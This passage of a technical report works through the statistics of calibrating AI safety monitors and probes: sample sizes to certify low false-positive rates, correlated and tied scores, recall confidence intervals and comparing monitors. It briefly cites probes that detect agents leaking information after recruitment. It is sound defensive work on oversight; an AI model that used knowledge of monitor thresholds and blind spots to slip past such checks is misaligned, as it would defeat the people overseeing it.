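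Even a large calibration set certifies only the overall FPR on similar traffic. If security engineers are 0.5% of users and the monitor flags a fifth of their harmless cases, those flags alone can bring the overall FPR to a limit of 0.1%. Certifying that limit separately for each group of users takes at least 2,995 harmless cases from each. Differences between sources of traffic can also be much larger than sampling error. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 messages from one public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection. With 10,000 independent cases, sampling error alone would rarely take the true rate above 1.2%.

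### A small calibration set uses only part of the budget

With 2,995 benign cases, the only threshold an operator can certify at 0.1% is the highest benign score. Its true FPR averages 1/2,996, or 0.033%, which is only a third of the limit. A larger set permits a higher r and brings the average closer to the limit. The last column in the table shows the recall of the equal-spread monitor from the previous section, which catches 43% of harmful cases at an FPR of exactly 0.1%.

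| r | Benign cases needed | Average true FPR | Range of true FPR in 90% of calibration sets | Recall at the average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.002% to 0.1% | 31% |
| 2 | 4,700 | 0.042% | 0.007% to 0.1% | 33% |
| 5 | 9,200 | 0.055% | 0.022% to 0.1% | 36% |
| 10 | 15,700 | 0.064% | 0.035% to 0.1% | 38% |
| 100 | 117,000 | 0.085% | 0.072% to 0.1% | 41% |

Using the smallest set lowers this monitor's recall by about 12 percentage points on average. The loss depends on how steep the ROC curve is in this region. The wide monitor from the previous section would drop only from 77% to 72%, while the narrow one would drop from 6% to about 1%.

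The range matters as much as the average. Two operators could correctly follow the same procedure to calibrate the equal-spread monitor, each on a different set of 3,000 cases, and end up with recalls of 11% and 43% without knowing which they had. With r = 10, the same 90% range of FPRs corresponds to recalls between about 31% and 43%.

For a large service, a shortage of data is a weak reason to accept such a loss. A service that handles 10 million cases a day receives 117,000 in about 17 minutes. Benign cases are scarce mainly before launch, when a developer has no live traffic, or when testers have to run long agent tasks to produce them. Live traffic also needs some checking, since it may contain harmful cases that would push the threshold up.

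### Conformal calibration controls the average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a calibration set to control a model's error rate without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Applied to a monitor, the standard version controls the average FPR over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compares this kind of control with a stricter kind that must hold for all but a small share of calibration sets. If k of n benign calibration cases raise an alarm, the average version accepts any threshold for which

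(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next case, which might also raise an alarm. With no alarms in the calibration set, the condition for a budget of 0.1% becomes 1/(n + 1) ≤ 0.001, so 999 cases are enough, about a third of the 2,995 that certification requires.

The threshold is again the highest benign score, and the true FPR follows a Beta(1, 999) distribution. The mean FPR is exactly 0.1%, but the FPR has a 37% chance (0.999^999) of exceeding 0.1%, a 14% chance of exceeding 0.2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasises that an operator who sets one threshold gets one draw from this distribution.

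With more data, the true FPR is no less likely to exceed 0.1%, but it tends to exceed it by less. The chance of exceeding 0.1% rises to 46% with 9,999 cases and 49% with 99,999. The true FPR has a 95% chance of being at or below 0.3% with 999 cases, 0.16% with 9,999 and 0.12% with 99,999.

A common guideline for conformal methods is also misleading at these rates. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. In its example, the target error rate is 10%, and 1,000 cases typically give a true rate between 8% and 12%. For a target of 0.1%, 1,000 cases give a true rate between 0.005% and 0.3% nine times out of ten. Matching the relative accuracy of the 10% example would take about 100,000 cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the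 variance of the true rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate and n is the number of calibration cases. The standard deviation relative to α is therefore about 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of alarms.

Average control is reasonable for a company that runs many monitors with one review team, or that recalibrates often on fresh data. Some thresholds will produce too many alarms and others too few, but the total will be about right. Average control also keeps more recall than certification on the same data, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found this advantage when monitors were used to detect errors in mathematical reasoning. Average control is a poor fit for a single monitor that blocks users at the same threshold for months.

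### Certifying a rate and measuring it

Certification shows that the FPR is below a limit but does not estimate it precisely. An operator may need a precise estimate to plan a review team or to compare two monitors. To get one, the tester keeps the threshold fixed and counts false alarms on new benign cases. The calibration set cannot be used for this, because the choice of r already determines how many of its cases raise an alarm.

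The precision of the measurement depends on the number of false alarms that the tester observes. If alarms are rare and independent, a count of k has a standard deviation of about √k, so the relative error is about 1/√k. To estimate the rate within a relative margin e, the tester needs about

k = (z/e)²

alarms, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence and 1.96 for 95%. For a margin of 30% at 90% confidence, the answer is 30 alarms. This is the "rule of 30" from the testing of speaker recognition, which Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, recommend for biometric tests in general. For a margin of 10% at 95% confidence, the answer is 384 alarms. Iyer's more exact table gives 386.

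Iyer says that testers applying the rule should fix the number of cases at the start by dividing 30 by the target error rate. For a target of 0.1%, that is 30,000 cases. Iyer warns against testing until 30 errors have occurred, because the size of the test would then be unknown in advance.

| Goal | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.01% | FPR of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the average FPR (conformal minimum) | 999 | 9,999 | 99,999 |
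| Certify at 95% confidence, r = 1 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Certify at 95% confidence, r = 10 | 15,700 | 157,000 | 1.6 million |
| Measure within 30% at 90% confidence | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Measure within 10% at 95% confidence | 384,000 | 3.8 million | 38 million |

Developers of malware detectors have reached similar numbers. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) considered FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1% and concluded that a proper test takes about a million benign files. They asked for a margin of 50% at 95% confidence, which requires about 15 alarms by the formula above. A million files is therefore the right order of magnitude at 0.001%, but about 15,000 would be enough at 0.1%.

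Berlin and Saxe also showed that small tests tend to make a detector look better than it is. The estimated FPR is correct on average, but it is more often too low than too high. If the true FPR is 0.1% and the tester uses 1,000 benign cases, there is a 37% chance of no false alarms, which gives an estimate of zero, and only a 26% chance of two or more, which gives an estimate that is too high. When Berlin and Saxe tested their own malware detector, the ROC curve from a smaller sample looked better at low FPRs than the curve from 1.3 million files.

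### Correlated cases and effective sample size

These sample sizes all assume that cases are independent. Requests in AI usage logs rarely are, because the same person asks many related questions and the same application sends many similar prompts. If one of a penetration tester's harmless requests triggers the monitor, that person's other requests are more likely to trigger it too.

Mansfield and Wayman describe the same problem in fingerprint and face recognition. They consider the rules of 3 and 30 too optimistic for biometric tests, because people differ in how often the system fails on them. Ten comparisons from each of a hundred people therefore carry less information than one comparison from each of a thousand. They recommend recruiting as many people as possible before collecting several samples from each.

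Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. If each user contributes k cases, and ρ is the correlation between two cases from the same user, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by this factor. For example, 100,000 exchanges from 2,000 users (50 each) with a within-user correlation of 0.2 have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so they are equivalent to about 9,300 independent exchanges.

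At a low FPR, ρ is roughly the chance that a second harmless exchange raises an alarm, given that another exchange by the same user did. A value of 0.2 is therefore quite plausible for users whose work resembles what the monitor is meant to detect. ρ is hard to estimate because a calibration set may contain only a few dozen high-scoring cases from which to judge how strongly they cluster.

In this example, an operator who treated the 100,000 exchanges as independent would set the threshold at the 84th-highest score for a false-positive budget of 0.1%. With an effective sample size of 9,300, the method allows only r = 5, which scales to roughly the 54th-highest score in the full set. This scaling is approximate because the Beta distribution is exact only for independent cases.

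Collecting more exchanges from the same users soon stops helping. As the number of exchanges per user, k, grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of users divided by the within-user correlation, ρ. For 2,000 users and a ρ of 0.2, that limit is 10,000, well short of the 29,956 independent cases needed to certify a rate of 0.01%. With the same correlation, the operator would need at least 6,000 users.

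Repeated cases from the same users are still worth collecting when new users are hard to recruit. Mansfield and Wayman compare two biometric tests that take equal effort, one with 200 volunteers making six attempts each and one with 240 volunteers making one attempt each. By the design-effect formula, the 1,200 repeated attempts give more information than the 240 independent ones unless ρ is above 0.8. An operator who does not trust any estimate of ρ can draw one random exchange from each user. The sample is then independent across users, but 2,000 users are too few to certify even a 0.1% false-positive rate.

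Near-duplicates are an extreme form of correlation. An application may send the same template thousands of times with small changes, and the copies carry little more information than a single prompt. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* built its calibration set from the first user message of each conversation and removed exact duplicates. It also removed messages that closely matched the probes' training data. A monitor tends to give unusually low scores to benign examples it has already learned, so keeping them would make the threshold too low.

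Removing duplicates changes which FPR the operator estimates. Suppose that one harmless template makes up 0.5% of live traffic and scores above the threshold. After deduplication it counts as one case among perhaps 10,000, so the monitor seems to be within a budget of 0.1%, but in use this template alone would produce an FPR of 0.5%. If the budget limits alarms per case, the operator should keep duplicates at their natural frequency and treat each template or customer as a cluster when calculating the effective sample size. Deduplication is appropriate if reviewers can dismiss every copy of a template at once.

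### Alarms add up over a session

The FPR per session, which can be much higher than the FPR per step, is easy to calculate if errors are independent. If each step of a harmless session has an FPR of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in k steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step becomes 18% per session over 200 steps. Errors within a session are seldom independent. Gao shows that without that assumption, a rate of p per step over k steps can produce a rate per session anywhere from p, if all the false alarms fall in the same sessions, to kp, if no session has more than one. In this example, the range is from 0.1% to 20%.

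The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole sessions, scoring each session by its highest-scoring step. Certifying 0.1% then takes 2,995 sessions, however correlated the steps are. An operator could instead aim for a per-step FPR of 0.0005%, which guarantees at most 0.1% per session of 200 steps, but certifying that rate takes about 599,000 independent steps. The 2,995 sessions contain that many steps, but the steps are not independent, so the operator can't use them to certify the per-step rate.

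When an operator calibrates on sessions, the mix of session lengths matters because a longer session has more chances to trigger an alarm. If steps were independent, a threshold with an FPR of 0.1% on 50-step calibration sessions would have an FPR of about 0.4% on 200-step sessions. The operator also has to decide where a session ends. Gao points out that a user's task may include several attempts by the agent. If the user sees one interruption per task, or a reviewer handles all the alarms from a task together, it is appropriate to treat the whole task as one case.

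### Tied scores

The Beta distribution is exact only when no two benign scores are equal. Probes usually produce few ties, but a language model that rates suspicion from 0 to 10 gives thousands of cases the same score. Suppose such a monitor scores 10,000 benign cases and gives two of them a 10 and sixty a 9. For a budget of 0.1%, the method selects the fifth-highest score, which is a 9. If the monitor raises an alarm only above 9, it produces two false alarms, or 0.02%. If it also raises one at 9, it produces 62, or 0.62%, about six times the budget.

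Gao proves that certification remains valid when scores are tied, as long as the monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. Ties can then make the true FPR lower than the Beta distribution predicts, but not higher. This guarantee no longer holds if the code uses "greater than or equal to" instead.

The safe choice can greatly reduce recall. In the example, the monitor would miss every harmful case that scored 9, because no threshold gives a false-positive rate between 0.02% and 0.62%. If twenty benign cases had scored 10, the threshold would be 10 and the monitor would never raise an alarm. More calibration data would not help in that case, because about 0.2% of benign traffic would still get the top score.

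A finer score solves the problem more directly. With a prompted model, you can get one from the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, as McKenzie and colleagues did, or by averaging several ratings of the same case. Probes can also produce ties at the top if the software converts their output to a probability and rounds it, because many very high scores then become exactly 1. Using the raw output avoids this.

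If the scores must stay coarse, the operator can raise an alarm on a random fraction of the tied cases. In the example, flagging about one in thirty of the cases that score 9 would use another 0.02 percentage points of the FPR budget, but it would catch only one in thirty of the harmful cases with that score. A second monitor that ranks the tied cases would probably catch more of them at the same FPR. The operator would then calibrate on the combined ranking.

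## Confidence intervals for recall when the threshold is itself an estimate

Recall measured at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% has sampling error from both the limited number of harmful cases and the limited number of benign cases used to set the threshold. The usual intervals for a proportion account only for the error from the harmful cases. The equal-spread monitor from the earlier sections, for example, catches 43% of harmful cases at this FPR. With 200 harmful and 10,000 benign cases, the 95% margin on its recall is about ±10 percentage points, but a tester who treated the threshold as known would report ±7.

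### Intervals for a fixed threshold

At a fixed threshold, each harmful case either raises an alarm or does not. If the cases are independent, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The simplest 95% interval for recall, called the Wald interval, is

observed recall ± 1.96 × √(observed recall × (1 − observed recall) / n_harmful)

The normal-approximation (Wald) interval for recall has zero width when the monitor catches all or none of the test attacks. If a monitor catches 20 of 20, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though a monitor with a true recall of 90% would catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

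The Wilson interval contains every recall r for which the observed recall lies within 1.96 standard errors of r, with the standard error calculated from r. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true recall at least 95% of the time, whatever that recall is, but it is usually a little wider than necessary.

| Caught | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
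| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% | 53% to 67% | 53% to 67% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for middling recall and a few hundred cases, but it matters a lot in small tests. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that with 20 cases, nominal 95% Wald intervals contain the true value only 85.1% of the time on average, and almost never when it is close to 0 or 1. Wilson intervals average 95.3%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models and found that Wald intervals still had only 92.5% coverage at 100 cases. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) also describes the Wilson interval's coverage and length as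 favourable.

A bootstrap interval can understate uncertainty when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. A bootstrap draws many new samples, with replacement, from the observed cases and uses the spread of the results as the interval. If the observed cases include no false alarms, no resample can include one either. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports a bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 0.0% for one false-positive rate, which, taken literally, would mean there is no uncertainty about that rate.

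Published recall figures often have wide intervals even before accounting for threshold error. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies probes that look for the moment when an AI agent gives in to recruitment and leaks information. It reports that one probe caught 82% of leaking calls, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 91%, which implies a sample of about 38 calls. Anthropic measured 83% recall for its coding-agent monitor on 52 real cases, which gives a similar interval of 70% to 91%.

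### Recall at a threshold and recall at a false-positive rate

An operator who has already fixed a threshold can report recall at that threshold with a Wilson interval and report the FPR separately. To compare monitors, people need recall at an FPR of exactly 0.1%, and the interval for that figure also has to account for error in estimating the threshold.

The interval for recall at a fixed threshold can differ substantially from the interval at a fixed FPR. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), which describes a software package for ROC curves, gives an example with a clinical score. At one chosen threshold, the 95% interval for sensitivity (recall) was 26% to 54%. With specificity fixed at 90%, meaning an FPR of 10%, it was 32.8% to 68.8%. The second interval is wider because the threshold varies with the sample, and it is higher probably because the chosen threshold was stricter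 than 90% specificity required.

For recall at a fixed FPR, the variance is approximately

recall(1 − recall)/n_harmful + slope² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n_benign

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity* (Zhou and Qin, 2003) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Linnet. The left-hand term is the ordinary binomial variance. In the right-hand term, FPR(1 − FPR)/n_benign is the variance of the true FPR at a threshold estimated from the benign sample. The slope of the ROC curve converts an error in FPR into an error in recall. The slope equals the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of benign scores there.

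For normal scores with equal spread, a mean harmful score of μ and a threshold of t, the slope is

slope = exp(μt − μ²/2)

The equal-spread monitor has an AUROC of 0.98, so μ is 2.90, and t is 3.09 at an FPR of 0.1%. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is about 116, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the FPR changes recall by 1.2 points. With 10,000 benign cases, the FPR has a standard deviation of 0.032 points, which becomes 3.7 points of recall. Sampling error from the 200 harmful cases has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, giving a combined standard deviation of 5.1 points and a 95% margin of ±10 points.

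The uncertainty added by estimating the threshold also depends on the ROC curve's shape. The wide monitor has the same AUROC but a slope of only 45 at this FPR, so estimating its threshold from 10,000 benign cases adds a standard deviation of 1.4 points to its recall instead of 3.7.

### How many harmful cases a test needs

The next table gives the 95% margin for the equal-spread monitor's recall at an FPR of 0.1%, in percentage points.

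| Harmful cases | 10,000 benign | 100,000 benign | 1 million benign | Threshold known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±15 | ±14 | ±14 | ±14 |
| 100 | ±12 | ±10 | ±10 | ±10 |
| 200 | ±10 | ±7 | ±7 | ±7 |
| 1,000 | ±8 | ±4 | ±3 | ±3 |
| Unlimited | ±7 | ±2 | ±1 | 0 |

With 10,000 benign cases, the margin of error on recall is ±7 percentage points even with unlimited attacks. A team in this position would do better to collect more benign traffic, which is usually easy to get, than more attacks. With 100,000 benign cases, nearly all the remaining error comes from the harmful cases, unless the team has close to a thousand of them.

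Quadrupling the number of harmful cases halves the part of the margin of error that comes from sampling them. If the threshold is known and recall is near 50%, a margin of ±10 points at 95% confidence requires about 96 cases, ±5 requires 384 and ±3 requires about 1,070. Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, tabulates such numbers for medical tests. A near-perfect monitor may catch every attack in the test, in which case the rule of three also gives an upper bound on its miss rate. Catching 29 of 29 attacks shows with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, and catching 299 of 299 shows that it is at least 99%.

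These counts assume independent attacks. Suppose a tester has 200 attacks, 20 from each of ten templates, and the correlation between outcomes within a template is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the effective sample size is about 19 and the margin of error at 50% recall is more than ±20 points. Clustered standard errors are the usual correction, but Bowyer and colleagues found that, with little data, intervals based on them also contained the true value less often than they should, so collecting more kinds of attack is safer.

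Ordinary operation rarely supplies enough harmful cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built AI scanners that search records of agents' work for faults in the tests themselves. Natural transcripts contained so few clear faults that they had to plant synthetic ones to develop the scanners, though they kept these out of the final evaluation. (Whether staged attacks resemble real ones is a matter for the section on deployed monitors.)

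Their sample-size calculation also shows how recall affects later conclusions. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more after finding no faults, they needed about 75 transcripts if human graders caught 80% of faults, and about 120 if a scanner caught 50%. Both numbers are 3 divided by the product of the fault rate and recall. If the scanner's true recall were 25%, finding no faults in 120 transcripts would rule out only rates of 10% or more.

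### When the variance formula breaks down

The formula treats the ROC curve as a straight line across the range of likely FPRs, which is reasonable when enough benign scores lie above the threshold. *FARE* (2026), a paper on image forensics, works out the case of 10,000 benign scores with the threshold at the tenth highest. The true FPR then has a 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171%. For the equal-spread monitor, this gives a recall between 35% and 49%, close to the formula's 35% to 50%. The two recall ranges differ more when there are fewer benign scores.

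| Benign cases | Threshold set at | Recall range by the formula | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10th-highest score | 35% to 50% | 35% to 49% |
| 3,000 | 3rd-highest score | 29% to 56% | 27% to 53% |
| 1,000 | Highest score | 20% to 65% | 13% to 59% |

The ranges include only threshold error and assume an unlimited number of harmful cases. With 1,000 benign cases, the formula gets the low end of the range badly wrong, which matters because operators most need to know when recall is low. For this monitor, about ten expected false alarms in the benign sample seems to be enough for the formula to be usable.

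In practice the tester also has to estimate the slope, which is harder because it requires the density of benign scores at a point that only one benign case in a thousand exceeds. Zhou and Qin warn that poor density estimates can greatly affect Linnet's interval even at the much less extreme false-positive rates used in medicine. The slope can also change abruptly when many attacks share a template and get nearly the same score. The ROC curve is then flat on one side of that score and almost vertical just past it, so no single slope describes it. The jailbreak family mentioned earlier appears to have such a curve.

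### Bootstrap and profile intervals from medicine

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem under the name of sensitivity at a fixed specificity. Most of their methods avoid estimating the slope. Zhou and Qin's uses a bootstrap with these steps:

1. Draw a resample of the harmful scores and a separate resample of the benign scores.
2. Set a new threshold from the resampled benign scores.
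3. Compute recall on the resampled harmful scores, after adding roughly two caught and two missed cases.
4. Repeat several hundred times and take the variance of the results.

The recommended interval, BTII, is the mean of the resampled recalls plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation. The added cases stop the interval from collapsing when recall is close to 0 or 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) adds one case to each cell of the outcome table before resampling, which has a similar benefit for F1.

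Zhou and Qin compared BTII with an older interval that takes adjusted percentiles of the resampled recalls. In one simulation with 20 patients and 20 controls, the older interval contained the true recall 71% of the time, and BTII contained it 93% of the time. They also applied both methods to a skin-cancer test with 21 melanoma patients and 51 others, where the estimated recall at 90% specificity was 71%. The older method gave an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes that estimate, while BTII gave 29% to 93%. Zhou and Qin acknowledge that BTII still performs poorly in small samples when recall is 95% or more.

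Later work improved on this. Shan (2017), in *A better confidence interval for the sensitivity*, proposed two intervals based on a profile variance method and found them generally better than BTII. Parakati (2017), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Sensitivity Under Controlled Specificity in Medical Tests*, explains a related approach that needs no resampling. For each candidate recall θ and threshold c, it computes

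(recall at c − θ)² / (θ(1 − θ)/n_harmful) + (FPR at c − target)² / (target(1 − target)/n_benign)

where the recall and FPR at c are the observed ones. In the simpler version, θ belongs to the 95% interval if some threshold brings this sum below 3.84. Parakati found that version too wide. On data from 30 cancerous and 23 healthy tissue samples it gave 9% to 87%, while a version that fixes c at a weighted average of two estimates gave 31% to 83%. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) extended the Wilson interval to an estimated threshold and developed an exact bootstrap for its variance, for one test or for a comparison of two.

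Zhou and Qin simulated specificities of 80% and 90% with 20 to 50 cases in each group, and Parakati used the same group sizes. Medical tests typically run at a specificity of 80%, 90% or 95%, so their FPR is 5% to 20%, which is 50 to 200 times 0.1%. The simulations may be somewhat more relevant than this gap suggests, because the expected number of benign scores above the threshold was only 2 to 10, the same as for 2,000 to 10,000 benign cases at an FPR of 0.1%. But coverage also depends on the shape of the far tail, which these simulations did not test. A team that wants to use one of these intervals at 0.1% should first simulate it with scores like its own.

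### Why resampling fails with few benign scores in the tail

Ready-made software will produce an interval at any FPR. pROC's *Compute the confidence interval of sensitivities at given specificities* describes a function that by default draws 2,000 bootstrap resamples, keeping the numbers of harmful and benign cases fixed, and uses percentiles of the resulting recalls as the interval. The function will accept a specificity of 99.9% even if the user has only a thousand benign cases.

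When the threshold is set at the highest score among 1,000 benign cases, about 63% of bootstrap resamples include that highest case and so get the same threshold. The rest get a lower one, so resampling the benign scores can raise recall on the same harmful cases but never lower it.

This error is worst when the calibration set lacks high-scoring benign cases. One time in twenty, a threshold set at the highest of 1,000 benign scores has a true FPR above 0.3%. The equal-spread monitor would then show a recall of 56% or more, although its recall at 0.1% is 43%. The bootstrap would raise the estimate further, so with a few hundred harmful cases the interval would probably exclude the true value. Drawing more resamples would not help, because resampling cannot add the benign cases missing from the calibration set.

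With ten benign scores at or above the threshold, the bootstrap works much better. The resampled threshold then usually falls between the 5th- and 17th-highest observed scores, which matches the exact range of the true FPR quite well.

Statistical theory agrees with this pattern. Whether the bootstrap works appears to depend on how many observations are beyond the quantile. It fails if that number stays fixed as the sample grows, and works if the number grows too. This would explain why *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) states that the ordinary bootstrap is not consistent for extreme quantiles, meaning that its error does not vanish as the sample grows, while *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) proves that it is valid for high quantiles. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a tester with 1,000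 benign cases has only about one beyond the threshold, so the bootstrap fails. With 100,000 cases, about 100 are beyond it, which is enough for the bootstrap to work.

### A joint bound on both error rates

A tester can certify the FPR and recall separately, without resampling or estimating slopes and densities. With 20,000 benign cases, the rank method from the previous section gives 97.5% confidence that a threshold at the 12th-highest score has a true FPR below 0.1%.

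The tester then fixes this threshold and runs the monitor on 200 harmful cases that were not used to set it. If the monitor catches 120, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on recall is 53% at 97.5% confidence. The FPR bound and the recall bound each have at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the tester can be at least 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1% and recall is at least 53%. Loosening the threshold until the FPR is exactly 0.1% cannot lower recall, so 53% is also a lower bound on recall at that FPR.

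The bound is conservative. For the equal-spread monitor, a threshold at the 12th-highest of 20,000 benign scores has an average FPR of 0.06%, where recall is 37%. With 200 harmful cases, the lower bound on recall would typically be about 30%. The 95% interval from the variance formula would start at around 34%, and the true recall at an FPR of 0.1% is 43%. Losing a few percentage points seems acceptable in return for a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the tail, though the guarantee still requires both samples to be independent and new cases to resemble them.

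An operator with abundant benign data can divide the 5% unevenly. Assigning 0.1% to the FPR and 4.9% to recall raises the bound in the example from 53% to 54%. With a million benign cases, the stricter certification has almost no downside.

*Statistical Inference for Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies with Multiple Comparisons* (Westphal and Zapf, 2021) describes the same equal split for sensitivity and specificity, and also a case that needs no split. If a team fixed the threshold beforehand and wants only to decide whether a monitor meets two requirements, such as an FPR below 0.1% and recall above 50%, it can test each requirement at 95% confidence. A monitor that should fail misses at least one requirement, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that requirement.

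Fixing the threshold on one part of the data and computing the bound on another is also established practice in medicine. *TRUST* (2026), a study of software that dismisses low-risk cases in breast cancer screening, chose thresholds on one subset and applied each once to a separate 80% of the data. It then computed a 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of cancers among dismissed cases.

### Comparing two monitors on the same cases

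When two monitors score the same harmful cases, both catch or both miss many of them, and only the cases where they disagree show which monitor is better. Suppose that, at fixed thresholds, monitor A catches 120 of 200 attacks and monitor B catches 104.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 96 | 24 |
| A misses | 8 | 72 |

If these results came from different sets of attacks, the difference of 8 points would have a margin of ±10, and the comparison would be inconclusive. Using the pairing, the variance of the difference is

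(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)²/200) / 200²

which gives a margin of ±5. McNemar's exact test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, gives a p-value of 0.007 for a split of 24 to 8.

Pairing can't make up for a very small test set. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared two ways of using a language model to check a scanner's alerts, and counted 13 wins and 7 losses for the new method, which gives a p-value of 0.26 under McNemar's test. The paper had only 21 false positives for measuring how many the method removed, and it estimates that detecting a ten-point improvement would take about 200.

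Monitors with fixed thresholds may also run at different FPRs. Gao compared a word-based detector of high-stakes requests with the same detector combined with an activation probe, using thresholds set beforehand for a 5% FPR budget. Adding the probe raised recall by 26 points (95% interval 15 to 43). At a 10% budget, the gain was 8 points (interval −2 to 22). In the 5% comparison, the realised FPR was 0.3% for the word-based detector and 0.7% for the combination, so some of the gain may come from a looser threshold. The result is a fair comparison of these two alarm policies, but it does not isolate the difference in recall at an equal FPR.

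*New Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Sensitivities* (Qin, Hsu and Zhou, 2005) recommends a bootstrap for that difference that keeps each case's two scores together and recomputes both thresholds in every resample. They again tested it at 80% and 90% specificity with 20 to 50 cases per group. Threshold errors partly cancel if the same benign cases score high on both monitors, but add up if different cases do. Suppose A and B both have a slope of 116 at an FPR of 0.1%, and their thresholds come from 10,000 benign cases, none of which scores above both thresholds. The margin on the 8-point difference grows from ±5 to ±12 points, and the comparison becomes inconclusive again. With 100,000 benign cases, the margin would be ±6 points.

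### Choosing the best of many monitors

A team that tries many monitors and reports the best result will usually overstate that monitor's recall, because the highest score partly reflects chance. Suppose probes from thirty layers of a model each have a true recall of 43%, measured with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. If the measurement errors were independent, the highest measured recall would average about 53%. Testing the probes on the same cases makes their measurement errors correlated, which reduces the overstatement. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest measured recall would average about 50%.

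*Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) points out that the bias is largest when the candidates are about equally good, because the choice then depends almost entirely on luck. An interval computed for the chosen candidate alone does not account for the selection. The paper recommends repeating the whole selection within each bootstrap resample. For monitors at very low FPRs, that procedure would still fail because the bootstrap itself fails in the tail.

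The joint bound extends easily to many candidate monitors. Westphal and Zapf divide the 5% by twice the number of candidates, because each has two error rates to bound. With twenty monitors, every bound needs 99.875% confidence. In the example with 20,000 benign cases, the certified threshold moves from the 12th-highest score to the 8th-highest. Even if the chosen monitor still caught 120 of 200 attacks at this stricter threshold, the lower bound on its recall would fall from 53% to 49%. This correction is stricter than necessary when the monitors' results are correlated. A bootstrap that accounts for the correlation performed better in Westphal and Zapf's simulations, although these too were designed for medical tests.

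Alternatively, the team can choose a monitor on half of the harmful cases and report recall on the other half. With 60 of 100 caught, the lower bound is 50%, about what the correction for twenty monitors gives on all 200. The correction lowers the bound less than splitting the cases does when there are only a few candidates, but more when there are hundreds. The team can also include several monitors in the final test. In simulations of diagnostic tests, *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints* (2019) found that evaluating several promising candidates, with a correction for their number, led to better final choices than evaluating only the apparent best.

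## Estimating rates beyond the observed data with tail models

An operator with 20,000 benign cases and a false-positive budget of 0.01% can expect only two of them to score above the threshold that exactly meets the budget. The operator cannot use the rank method described earlier to certify any threshold here at 95% confidence, because even a threshold at the highest benign score has a 14% chance of exceeding the budget. But if the highest few hundred scores thin out in a regular way, the operator can fit a curve to them and extend it to where there are few scores or none. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

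### The peaks-over-threshold method

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a cut-off u that only a small share p of benign scores exceed, such as the top 1%.
2. Subtract u from every score above it. The differences are the excesses.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood.
4. Use the fitted curve to find the score that a share α of benign traffic should exceed, where α is the target FPR. This score is the alarm threshold.

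The generalised Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. Under it, the chance that an excess is larger than x, and the resulting threshold, are

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

threshold = u + (σ/ξ) × ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

When ξ is zero, these become exp(−x/σ) and u + σ ln(p/α). This one family is enough because, under mild conditions, the excesses of almost any distribution approach a generalised Pareto form as the cut-off rises (Belzile and Davison, 2026, *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*). Averages of many observations approach a normal distribution in much the same way.

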